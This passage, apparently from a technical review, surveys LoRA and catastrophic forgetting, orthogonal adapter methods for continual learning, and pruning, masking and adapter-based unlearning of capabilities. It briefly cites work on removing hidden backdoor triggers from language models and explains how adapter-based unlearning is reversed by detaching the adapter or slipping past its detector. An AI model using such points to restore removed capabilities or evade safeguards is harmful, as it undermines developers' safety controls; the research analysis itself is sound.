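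In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent at rank 2,048 on mathematics, where the adapter's weight changes looked much like those of full fine-tuning. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 model trained on mathematics and shrank the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained components of similar size made forgetting worse. The experiment is good evidence that these intruders contribute to forgetting and that the new task needs them at much less than full strength.

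### Low rank does not prevent forgetting

The two-weight network from the start shows that a low-rank change can still ruin an earlier task. Training on task B moved its weights from (2, 0) to (0.5, −1.5), which ruined task A. The change, (−1.5, −1.5), is a matrix with one row, so it has rank 1, the lowest rank a change can have. A LoRA adapter with A = (1, 1) and B = −1.5 makes exactly this change. Another rank-1 adapter, with A = (0, 1) and B = −3, gives the weights (2, −3), which solve both tasks. The two adapters affect task A differently because they change the weights in different directions.

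The size of the change also matters, and a low rank doesn't limit it. Multiplying B by 100 makes the change 100 times larger without altering its rank. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of attention with a low-rank change. They found signs of a sharp transition from remembering to forgetting as the change grew, and another as the number of layers increased.

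Shuttleworth and colleagues saw similar effects in real models. At rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Setting α to 8 instead of twice the rank also increased forgetting but left accuracy on the new task the same, so someone who tunes an adapter only for its new task could easily miss the extra forgetting.

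Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, argue that adapters forget partly because they use their rank unevenly. They measure the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only 1.2. In a small Qwen2.5 model, adapters of rank 896 had an effective rank of just 361. Adding a term to the loss that rewards an even spread improved both learning and retention. These are perplexities, for which lower is better, after training on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa:

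| Method | New training data | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA, rank 896, with the added term | 4.53 | 14.65 |
| Full fine-tuning of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.56 |
| Three more tightly restricted methods | 9.7 to 11.5 | 13.0 to 13.2 |

At rank 896, the maximum for these matrices, the adapters could in principle make any change. The added term reduced forgetting without lowering that limit. Models trained with the restricted methods forgot least but also learned far less. Full fine-tuning, which Sawada and Goyal ran only once, did better than the improved LoRA on two other retention tests, code and mathematics. A weaker version of the added term also lowered Wikipedia perplexity on three models at every rank of 16 or more.

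Their results complicate the intruder explanation. Every method that learned the mixture well, including full fine-tuning, put most of its change into unfamiliar directions. The share was almost the same for LoRA with and without the added term (97% and 96%), although one of the two forgot much less. Shuttleworth and colleagues mainly counted intruders among the ten largest pieces of each matrix, so the two sets of results may be compatible. A large intruder probably does more harm than a change spread over many small ones.

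Other recent work suggests that LoRA alone is not enough to protect old abilities. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA caused a substantial drop in performance on the original domain, and adding a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation recovered about 4 percentage points. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), which studies the removal of hidden triggers from language models, finds that low rank alone is a poor explanation for when LoRA leaves earlier learning in place.

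The evidence conflicts most when a model learns several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost performance on old tasks faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest-rank adapters did worst. Each merge added new intruder dimensions, and the merged changes together can have a much higher rank than any single adapter.

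*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) found the opposite with BERT, another small language model, on four tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA. But final accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and only 59.5% with LoRA. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs one about ten times higher, so the adapters may have learned too little to cause much forgetting. In a separate set of runs on the same tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 15.5 points with elastic weight consolidation, but final accuracy was still 67.0%.

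Pandey attributes the reduced forgetting more to the frozen backbone than to the low rank. Forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the output layer gave results close to LoRA's. Pandey's sequential experiment tested whether the model could still do an old task without retraining. Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained each task's output layer before testing, so they measured whether the network's internal features still supported the task.

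## O-LoRA and InfLoRA: keeping the adapters of successive tasks apart

If a system knows which task an input belongs to, it can switch on that task's adapter alone. If it doesn't, a common approach is to train a new adapter for each task, freeze it afterwards and leave all the adapters active. After t tasks, a layer's weights are then

W_t = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_tA_t

with LoRA's scaling factor left out. Each new adapter also changes the outputs for earlier tasks, so it can cause forgetting even though the earlier adapters stay fixed.

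Orthogonal low-rank adaptation (O-LoRA) and interference-free low-rank adaptation (InfLoRA) limit the directions in which each new adapter can change the weights. They let every task change every weight, but in different directions, whereas PackNet keeps tasks apart by giving them different weights.

### The condition for no interference

Suppose x is an input that the layer received in an earlier task. Adding adapter t changes the layer's output for x by B_tA_tx. Training can give B_t any values, so the only way to guarantee no change is

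A_t x = 0 for every input x from earlier tasks

If every adapted layer meets this condition, each layer passes on the same values as before, so the network's outputs for those inputs cannot change. The condition is stricter than it has to be, since a small change in the output often leaves the answer the same.

In the two-weight network from the start, the first task has the input (1, 0) and the answer 2, and the second has the input (1, 1) and the answer −1. Suppose the weights start at zero and training on the first task gives A₁ = (2, 1) and B₁ = 1. The weights are then (2, 1), which solves the first task. Here are two possible adapters for the second task:

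```
                                    A2        B2    weights   task 1   task 2
before the second adapter                           (2, 1)      2        3
A2 at right angles to A1            (1, -2)    4    (6, -7)     6       -1
A2 at right angles to task 1 input  (0, 1)    -4    (2, -3)     2       -1
```

Both adapters solve the second task. The one at right angles to the old input leaves the first task's prediction at 2, while the one at right angles to the old adapter changes it to 6.

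### O-LoRA: a penalty on overlapping adapters

An earlier method, orthogonal gradient descent, keeps each update at right angles to the gradients of old data. This means storing those gradients, which is impractical for a large language model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed using the old adapters as a stand-in, on the hypothesis that they already record the directions that mattered for their tasks. O-LoRA adds this penalty to the new task's loss:

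λ Σᵢ ‖AᵢA_tᵀ‖², summed over all earlier tasks i

Each entry of AᵢA_tᵀ is the dot product of a row of the old matrix and a row of the new one. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these entries, so it is zero when every new row is at right angles to every old row.

The penalty approximates the condition above to the extent that an old adapter's rows point along its task's inputs. We have some reason to expect this, because each training example adds a multiple of its input to the rows of A. But the rows also keep part of their random starting values. In the two-weight network, the first task's input has a zero in second place, so the second entry of A₁ keeps its starting value of 1 throughout training. Without that 1, A₁ would be (2, 0) and the row at right angles to it would be (0, 1), as the condition requires. Rank also limits the approximation, because an adapter with eight rows cannot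 represent inputs that span more than eight directions.

*Octopus* (2026) makes a similar objection in terms of gradients. The old task is protected if the new update is at right angles to that task's gradients. Keeping the update at right angles to the old adapter's parameters doesn't guarantee this, because the parameters and gradients can point in different directions. O-LoRA's penalty may also fail to reach zero, and according to *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (2024), the subspaces of different tasks can still overlap under O-LoRA.

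Papers also differ on which matrix the penalty applies to. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) applies it to the rows of A, as above. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) applies it to the columns of B, which is also what Wang and colleagues' equations imply, because they swap the two letters. Applying the penalty to B is further from the condition, because it makes the new adapter's contribution point in a different direction from the old one's, but that contribution can still be large on old inputs. *Learning Attentional Mixture of LoRAs for Language Model Continual Learning* (2024) uses this argument to conclude that orthogonal weights are not enough to prevent forgetting.

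### How well the penalty works

Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA mainly on T5-large, a language model. The shorter benchmark has four text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, in three different orders. The longer one has fifteen tasks, again in three orders, with 1,000 training examples each. These are average accuracies after the last task:

| Method | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks |
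|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Replay of old examples | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| LFPT5 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| A separate model per task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

LFPT5 trains a prompt that also generates imitations of old examples for the model to train on. Wang and colleagues report that O-LoRA improves on LFPT5 by more than 24%, but the average scores they report for the two methods differ by only 3.1 points on four tasks and 0.4 on fifteen.

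Most of the improvement over a shared adapter comes from giving each task a new adapter and freezing the old ones. Adding the penalty improves the result by another 9.4 points on four tasks and 8.4 on fifteen. On the fifteen tasks, O-LoRA's accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 72.3% depending on the task order. Wang and colleagues changed the penalty's weight for some tasks in the long sequences, using values from 0.02 to 5. It would be hard to choose these weights for tasks that haven't arrived yet.

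The model gets no task label at test time, but each prompt contains an instruction and a list of possible answers, which provide much of the same information.

O-LoRA also preserved general knowledge better. Wang and colleagues started with a LLaMA-7B model that scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. After training on the four tasks in sequence, the model scored 23.3% with one shared adapter, 28.6% with a new adapter for each task and no penalty, and 33.6% with O-LoRA.

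### InfLoRA: building A from the inputs

Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, aim at the condition directly. They choose A before training, using the inputs of the old and new tasks, and then train only B. In LoRA's notation (Liang and Li also swap the letters), the procedure for one layer is:

1. Run the new task's data through the layer and collect its inputs as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Remove the part of each input that lies in the directions used by old tasks: Ĥ = H − MMᵀH. The columns of M are unit vectors at right angles to one another that span those directions.
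3. Use singular value decomposition to find the r directions that capture most of Ĥ, and make them the rows of A.
4. Freeze A, start B at zero and train B on the new task.
5. Merge BA into the layer's weights.
6. Collect the layer's inputs for this task again and add their main directions to M.

In the two-weight network, M contains only the direction (1, 0). Removing the component in that direction from the new input (1, 1) leaves A = (0, 1), the row that left the first task unchanged in the table above.

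Training B alone works because of how its gradient relates to that of the full matrix. As shown for LoRA, B has the gradient δy (Ax)ᵀ, while the full matrix would have δy xᵀ. An update to B with learning rate η therefore changes the layer's weights by

−η (δy xᵀ) AᵀA

The rows of A are orthonormal, so multiplying by AᵀA projects each row of the ordinary gradient onto their span. Training B is therefore the same as fine-tuning the whole matrix while confining its updates to a subspace chosen in advance. Liang and Li used Adam, which rescales the updates, so the equivalence isn't exact in their experiments, but the change to the matrix still stays inside the subspace.

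InfLoRA stores the directions in M rather than old images. It keeps only some of the input directions, since the inputs of even one task could span the whole space. For each task, M gains just enough directions to cover a set share of the inputs' total squared length, and the directions left out are unprotected. On one benchmark, this share started at about 98% and rose to 100% by the last task, on a schedule that requires knowing the number of tasks.

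As M grows, fewer directions remain for new tasks, much as PackNet runs out of free weights. Once M is larger than the remaining space, InfLoRA saves memory by storing the remaining directions instead. Liang and Li report that every layer still had plenty of remaining directions at the end of their task sequences.

### InfLoRA on images

Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on a vision transformer, an image model built from attention layers, which had already trained on a large version of ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which they split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They split DomainNet, with 345 classes, into five. At test time, the model had to choose among all the classes without knowing the task. The table shows final accuracy over five trials:

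| Method | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 70.96 | 64.32 | 56.98 | 71.69 |
| CODA-Prompt | 73.09 | 71.47 | 67.28 | 73.23 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 76.82 | 75.06 | 66.88 | 71.48 |
| InfLoRA | 77.52 | 75.65 | 71.01 | 74.53 |
| Training on all tasks together | 81.14 | 81.14 | 81.14 | 77.72 |

The two prompt methods train extra input vectors instead of adapters. HiDe-Prompt keeps a separate set for each task and predicts which one to use. InfLoRA's lead is largest on the longest sequence of tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, InfLoRA scored 86.51%, about the same as CODA-Prompt's 86.62%.

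In an ablation on ImageNet-R with 20 tasks, a random A gave 56.17% accuracy. An A built from the new inputs, without removing the old directions, gave only 40.73%, probably because the tasks share many directions, so an adapter aimed at the new inputs also affects the old ones. Random rows at right angles to the old directions gave 68.79%, and the full method gave 71.01%. Avoiding the old directions therefore accounts for most of the benefit.

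Besides interference between adapters, InfLoRA falls short of joint training because the output layer has to separate classes that the model never saw together. When Liang and Li stored the mean and covariance of each class's features and used them to retrain the output layer, accuracy rose from 75.65% to 79.78% on ten ImageNet-R tasks and from 86.51% to 91.59% on CIFAR-100. They also changed the optimiser for this test, so some of the gain may come from that change.

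### Sequences of tasks in language models

In later tests, language models trained with either method still forgot earlier tasks. Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, compared the two methods on T5-large with two sets of fifteen tasks. One set mixes summarisation, question answering, dialogue and other tasks, and the other contains only classification. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best score to its final score. The figures below are averages over two task orders.

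| Method | Mixed tasks: score | Forgetting | Classification: score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 7.2 | 47.8 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
| New adapters, no constraint | 14.5 | 39.2 | 61.8 | 14.8 |
| O-LoRA | 29.6 | 15.6 | 71.1 | 3.9 |
| InfLoRA | 39.7 | 8.3 | 75.5 | 3.8 |
| GainLoRA with O-LoRA | 47.3 | 2.6 | 74.7 | 2.8 |
| GainLoRA with InfLoRA | 46.3 | 2.5 | 77.8 | 1.0 |

With T5, InfLoRA does better than O-LoRA, as the non-interference condition would suggest, but still loses 8.3 points on the mixed tasks. Llama-2-7B loses more on those tasks, 11 to 15 points with InfLoRA and 16 to 20 with O-LoRA. T5 produces its answers as text, without a new output layer for each task, so its forgetting must come from adapters that still affect old inputs. Either M leaves out directions that matter, or the test inputs contain directions that the training inputs lacked.

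GainLoRA, the method Liang and Li introduce there, multiplies each adapter's contribution by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the input. The newest gate starts at exactly 0 for old inputs. Training keeps it near 0 by removing from each update to the gate network any part that would change the gate's value for those inputs. Ideally, the new adapter is off for old tasks, so it no longer matters whether its A is at right angles to their inputs. Without the constraint on updates, GainLoRA with O-LoRA fell from 47.8% to 23.0% on one order of the mixed tasks, lower than O-LoRA alone.

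Baseline scores vary widely in these comparisons. A single shared adapter on T5-large averaged 41.6% on fifteen classification tasks here and 1.6% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The task orders and settings differed, but the gap is a reason to distrust large improvements over a baseline that another group might have trained better.

### Replay as a competitor

Replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data, did poorly in Wang and colleagues' comparison. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue that such comparisons are unfair because they often test replay without information about when one task ends and the next begins, while giving that information to the other methods. In their own runs on T5, even this simple version of replay, storing 2% of the examples, scored 76.9% on four tasks and 69.1% on fifteen, about level with the O-LoRA figures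 of 75.4% and 68.8% that they cite from another paper.

Replay improved when it also used the task boundaries. Storing ten random examples from each of the fifteen tasks after training on that task gave an accuracy of 71.5%. SuRe instead stores the examples that the model predicts worst, and at inference it uses a running average of its single adapter's weights. This full version scored 78.1% and 75.1%, close to the 80.0% and 76.3% for joint training.

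Newer orthogonal methods narrow the gap on short sequences. Under a second group of settings, Hazard and colleagues compared SuRe with published results for OLieRA, the method from the Lie groups paper. OLieRA led by 79.6% to 78.1% on four tasks, but SuRe led by 77.9% to 72.6% on fifteen. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), O-LoRA had the highest overall score in one setting, at 0.627. In another, it scored 0.111 less than a method that stores activations from old tasks, and it was the worst at learning new tasks.

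The main objection to replay is that old data may be unavailable. Wang and colleagues cite privacy, which is a serious concern for medical records or private messages even if ten examples per task would be enough. Replay meant to preserve a model's original abilities would need the model's training data, but *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that developers who release a model's weights almost never release that data. The paper's method replays substitute data instead and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The paper reports that this limits forgetting, including with LoRA.

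Replay can also be combined with control over directions. Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, find that forgetting is worse when the gradients of successive tasks conflict. They use stored examples to initialize each adapter so that it reconciles the old and new gradients.

### Selecting one adapter per input

Keeping the adapters separate and using only one at a time removes all interference. *Data Efficient Adaptation in Large Language Models via Continuous Low-Rank Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats this approach as impractical to deploy but as an upper limit on how well a method can retain each task. Other methods can still be more accurate, because separately trained adapters cannot benefit from training on other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' results, separate models scored 70.0% on the four similar tasks,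 compared with 75.8% for O-LoRA and 80.0% for joint training. On the fifteen more varied tasks, separate models scored highest, 8.5 points above O-LoRA.

Selecting an adapter also requires the task identity or a good guess at it. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) infers the task from stored statistics about each task's inputs, which it can compute for a new task without revisiting old data. *CaLLM* (2026) also routes inputs to adapters. Searching for better learning rates and training lengths for its replay and elastic weight consolidation baselines didn't change how they ranked against it on any task. But routing can pick the wrong adapter, and an input from an unfamiliar task may have no suitable one.

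Complete separation may also be wasteful. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) found that adapters trained on different tasks overlap substantially, and that earlier adapters can often represent later tasks. Their method learns whether to add a new adapter or reuse old ones. It used 20% to 70% fewer active adapters and was at least as accurate as the best existing methods. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) goes further, claiming that one shared set of directions, updated as tasks arrive, can replace hundreds of adapters. O-LoRA penalises such overlap, and InfLoRA prevents it wherever a new task needs directions that M already contains.

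## Removing a capability after training with masks, pruning or adapters

Continual learning methods decide which weights belong to a task before or during training on it. Ordinary pretraining doesn't assign weights to capabilities, so removing one from a finished model by pruning or masking requires finding the weights behind it. Researchers have looked for them by comparing how neurons respond to forget and retain data, by measuring gradients on the forget data, and by training a mask. Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds an adapter that suppresses the capability.

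### Scoring neurons on forget and retain data

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove whole neurons, mostly from the fully connected layers of language models. They run text from the forget and retain sets through the model, record each neuron's activation z, and compute a score:

I(D, n) = average of |z| for neuron n over the data D

Score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

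The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method, called selective pruning, deletes the neurons with the highest scores by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Here are three invented neurons, with code as the forget set and ε = 0.01:

```
            average |z|     average |z|
            on code         on other text     score
neuron 1      0.80             0.10            7.3
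neuron 2      2.00             1.60            1.2
neuron 3      0.03             0.001           2.7
```

Pruning removes neuron 1 first. Neuron 2 responds most strongly to code, but pruning keeps it because it responds almost as strongly to other text. Coding ability that depends on shared neurons like this one therefore survives until pruning starts to damage the model's other abilities.

Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. When accuracy on code fell by 35%, accuracy on general text fell by 5%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

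Removing a narrower capability does less damage to a model's other capabilities. An image classifier made to forget rockets, one of its 100 classes, fell from 93.9% to zero accuracy on rockets, but only from 89.8% to 89.4% on the other classes. A model retrained from scratch without rockets scored 90.1% on those classes.

Pruning also removed coding ability more easily from OPT and Galactica than from Pythia. OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make a network more redundant and so harder to prune selectively. They now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but this remains a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways.

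### Choosing weights by their gradients

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, select weights to retrain instead of weights to delete. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, computes the gradient of a loss L_f on the forget set and keeps the weights with the largest gradients:

mᵢ = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θᵢ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

θ_new = θ + m ⊙ Δθ

The threshold γ is usually the median, so half of the weights stay frozen. SalUn then trains the rest to give wrong labels to images in the forget set and correct labels to images in the retain set.

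In the main experiment, an image classifier had to forget a random 10% of its training images, and the target was a network retrained without them. The retrained network still classified about 95% of those images correctly because it had learned from similar ones. Fan and colleagues therefore scored each method by its average gap from the retrained network on four measures: error on the images to be forgotten, accuracy on the retained images, accuracy on new images, and the result of an attack designed to identify which images were in the training data. SalUn's average gap was 1.15 percentage points, compared with 2.26 for the best competing method and 7.15 for training on wrong labels without the mask. SalUn took under 3 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining.

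The selection rule uses only forget data, so a weight that matters for everything can pass the threshold as easily as one that matters only for the forget set. Gradient size also doesn't measure stored knowledge. In the one-weight network introduced at the start, w = 2 solves task A perfectly, so task A's gradient is zero even though w holds everything the network has learned about it. The choice of weights still matters in practice. When Fan and colleagues made an image generator forget aeroplanes, replacing the SalUn mask with a random one damaged its pictures of other things.

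### Training a mask to find the weights

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, train a mask over the frozen weights of GPT-2, an early language model. The mask m marks the weights to remove, so the remaining model f_rem uses the weights (1 − m) ⊙ θ. Each weight has a trainable number lᵢ, and the selection rule is:

mᵢ = 1 if σ((lᵢ + noise)/τ) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

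Here σ is the sigmoid and τ is a constant that sets how sharply it switches. Training uses the straight-through estimator, as Piggyback does, to minimise

L = λ₁ KL(uniform ‖ f_rem) on the target facts

  + λ₂ KL(f ‖ f_rem) on other facts

  + λ₃ KL(f ‖ f_rem) on ordinary text

  + λ₄ × average of σ(lᵢ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows the more they differ. The first term pushes the remaining model towards giving every word the same probability as an answer to the target questions. The next two terms keep its other predictions close to those of the original model f, and the last limits how many weights the mask removes.

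The targets were small groups of 11 to 19 facts, such as "a house is a building". The table shows how much perplexity changed in the smallest GPT-2, averaged over seven groups:

| Removed | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights chosen by the mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Equally many random weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
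| Neurons chosen by the mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Equally many random neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Bayazit and colleagues found that removing individual weights suppressed the target facts, even when they were phrased differently, and left the rest almost intact. Removing neurons chosen by a mask damaged other facts more than removing neurons at random. The researchers think that a single neuron may represent several things at once, which would prevent a mask over neurons from separating the target facts from other knowledge.

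On average, each mask removed 1.4% of the weights in the upper half of the network, or about 600,000 of about 42 million, to suppress fewer than 20 facts. At Thinking Machines Lab's rough figure of 2 bits per weight, 600,000 weights could store far more than 20 facts. The mask therefore seems to block the facts rather than isolate the smallest set of weights that contains them.

### Pruned concepts that return

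Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They did not test how quickly a pruned model relearns the behaviour, because retraining large models is expensive.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on small models. They trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. To find the neurons for place names, they ranked all neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words. They then set the top half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the original data. These are F1 scores for all types of name, on a scale from 0 to 1:

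| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes over the data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost all of its performance after two passes. DistilGPT2 lost much less performance from targeted pruning than from random pruning, which suggests that the ranking missed the neurons the model relied on most. Lo and colleagues nevertheless take its drop in performance as confirmation that they removed important features.

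In both small models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, the concept of place names moved to earlier layers after retraining. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names (22%). After retraining, its share among the surviving neurons was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. In DistilGPT2, the peak moved from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers. Neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to related words before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

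The speed of this recovery doesn't show that knowledge of place names survived the pruning. The retraining data contained labelled place names, and the original models had learned the task in only three passes over the same data. A model with no trace of the concept might have learned it just as fast. By Deeb and Roger's standard, a relearning test has to check facts that the retraining data doesn't contain.

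Bayazit and colleagues came closer to such a test. They removed facts relevant to 363 questions in a multiple-choice quiz, trained the pruned model on the quiz's separate training questions, and then tested it on the 363. When they trained only a new output layer, the pruned model scored 22.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, while the unpruned model scored 37.2%. With LoRA, the gap shrank from 14.4 points to 4.0, and with full fine-tuning it was 3.6. When they had removed neurons instead of individual weights, both LoRA and full fine-tuning closed the gap. They leave open whether the knowledge had survived in the pruned model or came back during training.

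More recent relearning tests, including Ataee and Triantafillou's (2026), have mostly covered methods that fine-tune the model to forget. The problem they found with collapsed models could also arise after pruning, since a model that has lost 20% of its accuracy on ordinary text may relearn code slowly simply because it is damaged.

### Whether knowledge is too spread out to find

A common argument against locating capabilities after training is that ordinary training does nothing to keep them separate. Weights that encode a harmful skill also serve harmless ones, so deleting them damages the harmless skills too. The network may also have several ways to produce the same answer, so deleting one leaves the others. If both are true, pruning cannot remove the harmful skill without damaging others.

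The neuron results support the first part of this argument. Removing coding ability from OPT-6.7B damaged its performance on general text, and removing facts from GPT-2 at the level of neurons damaged its recall of other facts. The evidence for backup routes is weaker. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after each pruning step because earlier research had found that other parts of a network can take over the function of a pruned part. Recalculating worked only slightly better than pruning everything in one step.

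Pruning can sometimes be selective. It worked well on rockets, and removing individual weights suppressed facts in GPT-2 with almost no effect on other text. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why some targets are easier. They studied image classifiers trained on partly corrupted data. Some corrupted images shared a small visual trigger that an attacker had linked to one class, while others had random wrong labels. An earlier method that edits a small set of important weights did well on the trigger but failed badly on the random labels. Schoepf and colleagues think the network stores a shared pattern in a few places, whereas unrelated errors have no common location. By this account, rockets would be an easy target because they look alike. Computer code also has strong regularities, but it shares many of them with other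 text.

Even a clean deletion doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. When Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts from different random starts, the masks had only 3% to 4% of their weights in common. Either of two simple networks could produce this result:

```
                                  both weights   without a   without b
a and b in a chain: a x b              6             0           0
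a and b side by side: a + b            5             3           2

(a = 2, b = 3)
```

When two weights form a chain, removing either one stops the output, so two masks can each succeed without sharing any weights, but each mask leaves the other weight intact. When the weights work side by side, each supports part of the answer, so removing both has a larger effect than removing one. GPT-2 shows signs of both arrangements. Each mask worked alone, as in a chain, but removing the weights from three masks together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for one mask. It also raised perplexity on other facts by 45, compared with less than 1 for one mask. Each mask had therefore left in place many weights that helped produce the target facts.

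Pruning can stop a model from expressing particular knowledge, sometimes with little loss of its other abilities. Finding every weight that contributes to that knowledge is much harder, and testing the pruned model's answers cannot confirm that all of them have been found.

### Unlearning with adapters

LoRA can suppress a capability without any search for the weights behind it. The model stays frozen, and an adapter trains on the forget set until the combined model gives a refusal or a wrong answer. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, use this to handle removal requests that arrive one after another. In the LoRA notation used earlier, their loss for request t is

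L = L_refuse + λ ‖B_{t−1}ᵀ B_t‖²

The first term trains the model to answer "I don't know" or to give random labels. The second, adapted from O-LoRA, penalises overlap with the directions the adapter used for the previous request, with λ set to 0.1. This penalty applies to the columns of B. As with O-LoRA, it doesn't guarantee that behaviour on earlier inputs stays the same.

Their system, called O3, also has a separate detector that estimates how closely an input x resembles the forget data. It gives a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and each adapted layer then computes

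h′ = W₀h + w(x) · BAh

where h is the layer's input. For an unrelated question, w(x) is close to 0 and the original model answers. O3 therefore needs no retain data.

Gao and colleagues tested O3 with Llama-2-7B on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After three removal requests, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 15.5% on the authors to be forgotten and from 85.8% to 84.9% on the others. With SOPO, a leading method that updates the whole model, the final figures were 34.5% and 80.2% respectively. O3 did less well on a task that sorts users' requests by purpose. After the third removal, the model still correctly classified 40.6% of the examples it was meant to forget.

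O3 keeps its accuracy on other questions largely because the original model is still available to answer them. For the same reason, detaching the adapter restores the unlearned knowledge without retraining. With w(x) = 0, the layer computes W₀h, exactly as it did before unlearning. By Deeb and Roger's definition, no information has been removed from the weights, since W₀ is unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which inserts small trainable matrices after the fully connected layers, makes the same point about its own adapters and presents them as pluggable.

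A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the adapter attached, so users cannot remove it. The system then works as access control, and its reliability depends on the detector. If the detector misclassifies a question about a forgotten author as unrelated to the forget data, the original model answers it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the adapter out.

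Merging the adapter into the weights takes away that simple option. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) subtracts the adapters for all the requests from the base weights:

W = W₀ − λ Σₖ ΔWₖ

Adapters trained for different removal requests overlap unless they are constrained, and merging overlapping adapters damages performance on retained data. One method trains the adapters in orthogonal subspaces so that they can be merged and no router is needed at inference. The merged model still needs a relearning test, because an adapter can block an answer late in the network while leaving the knowledge behind it in earlier layers.

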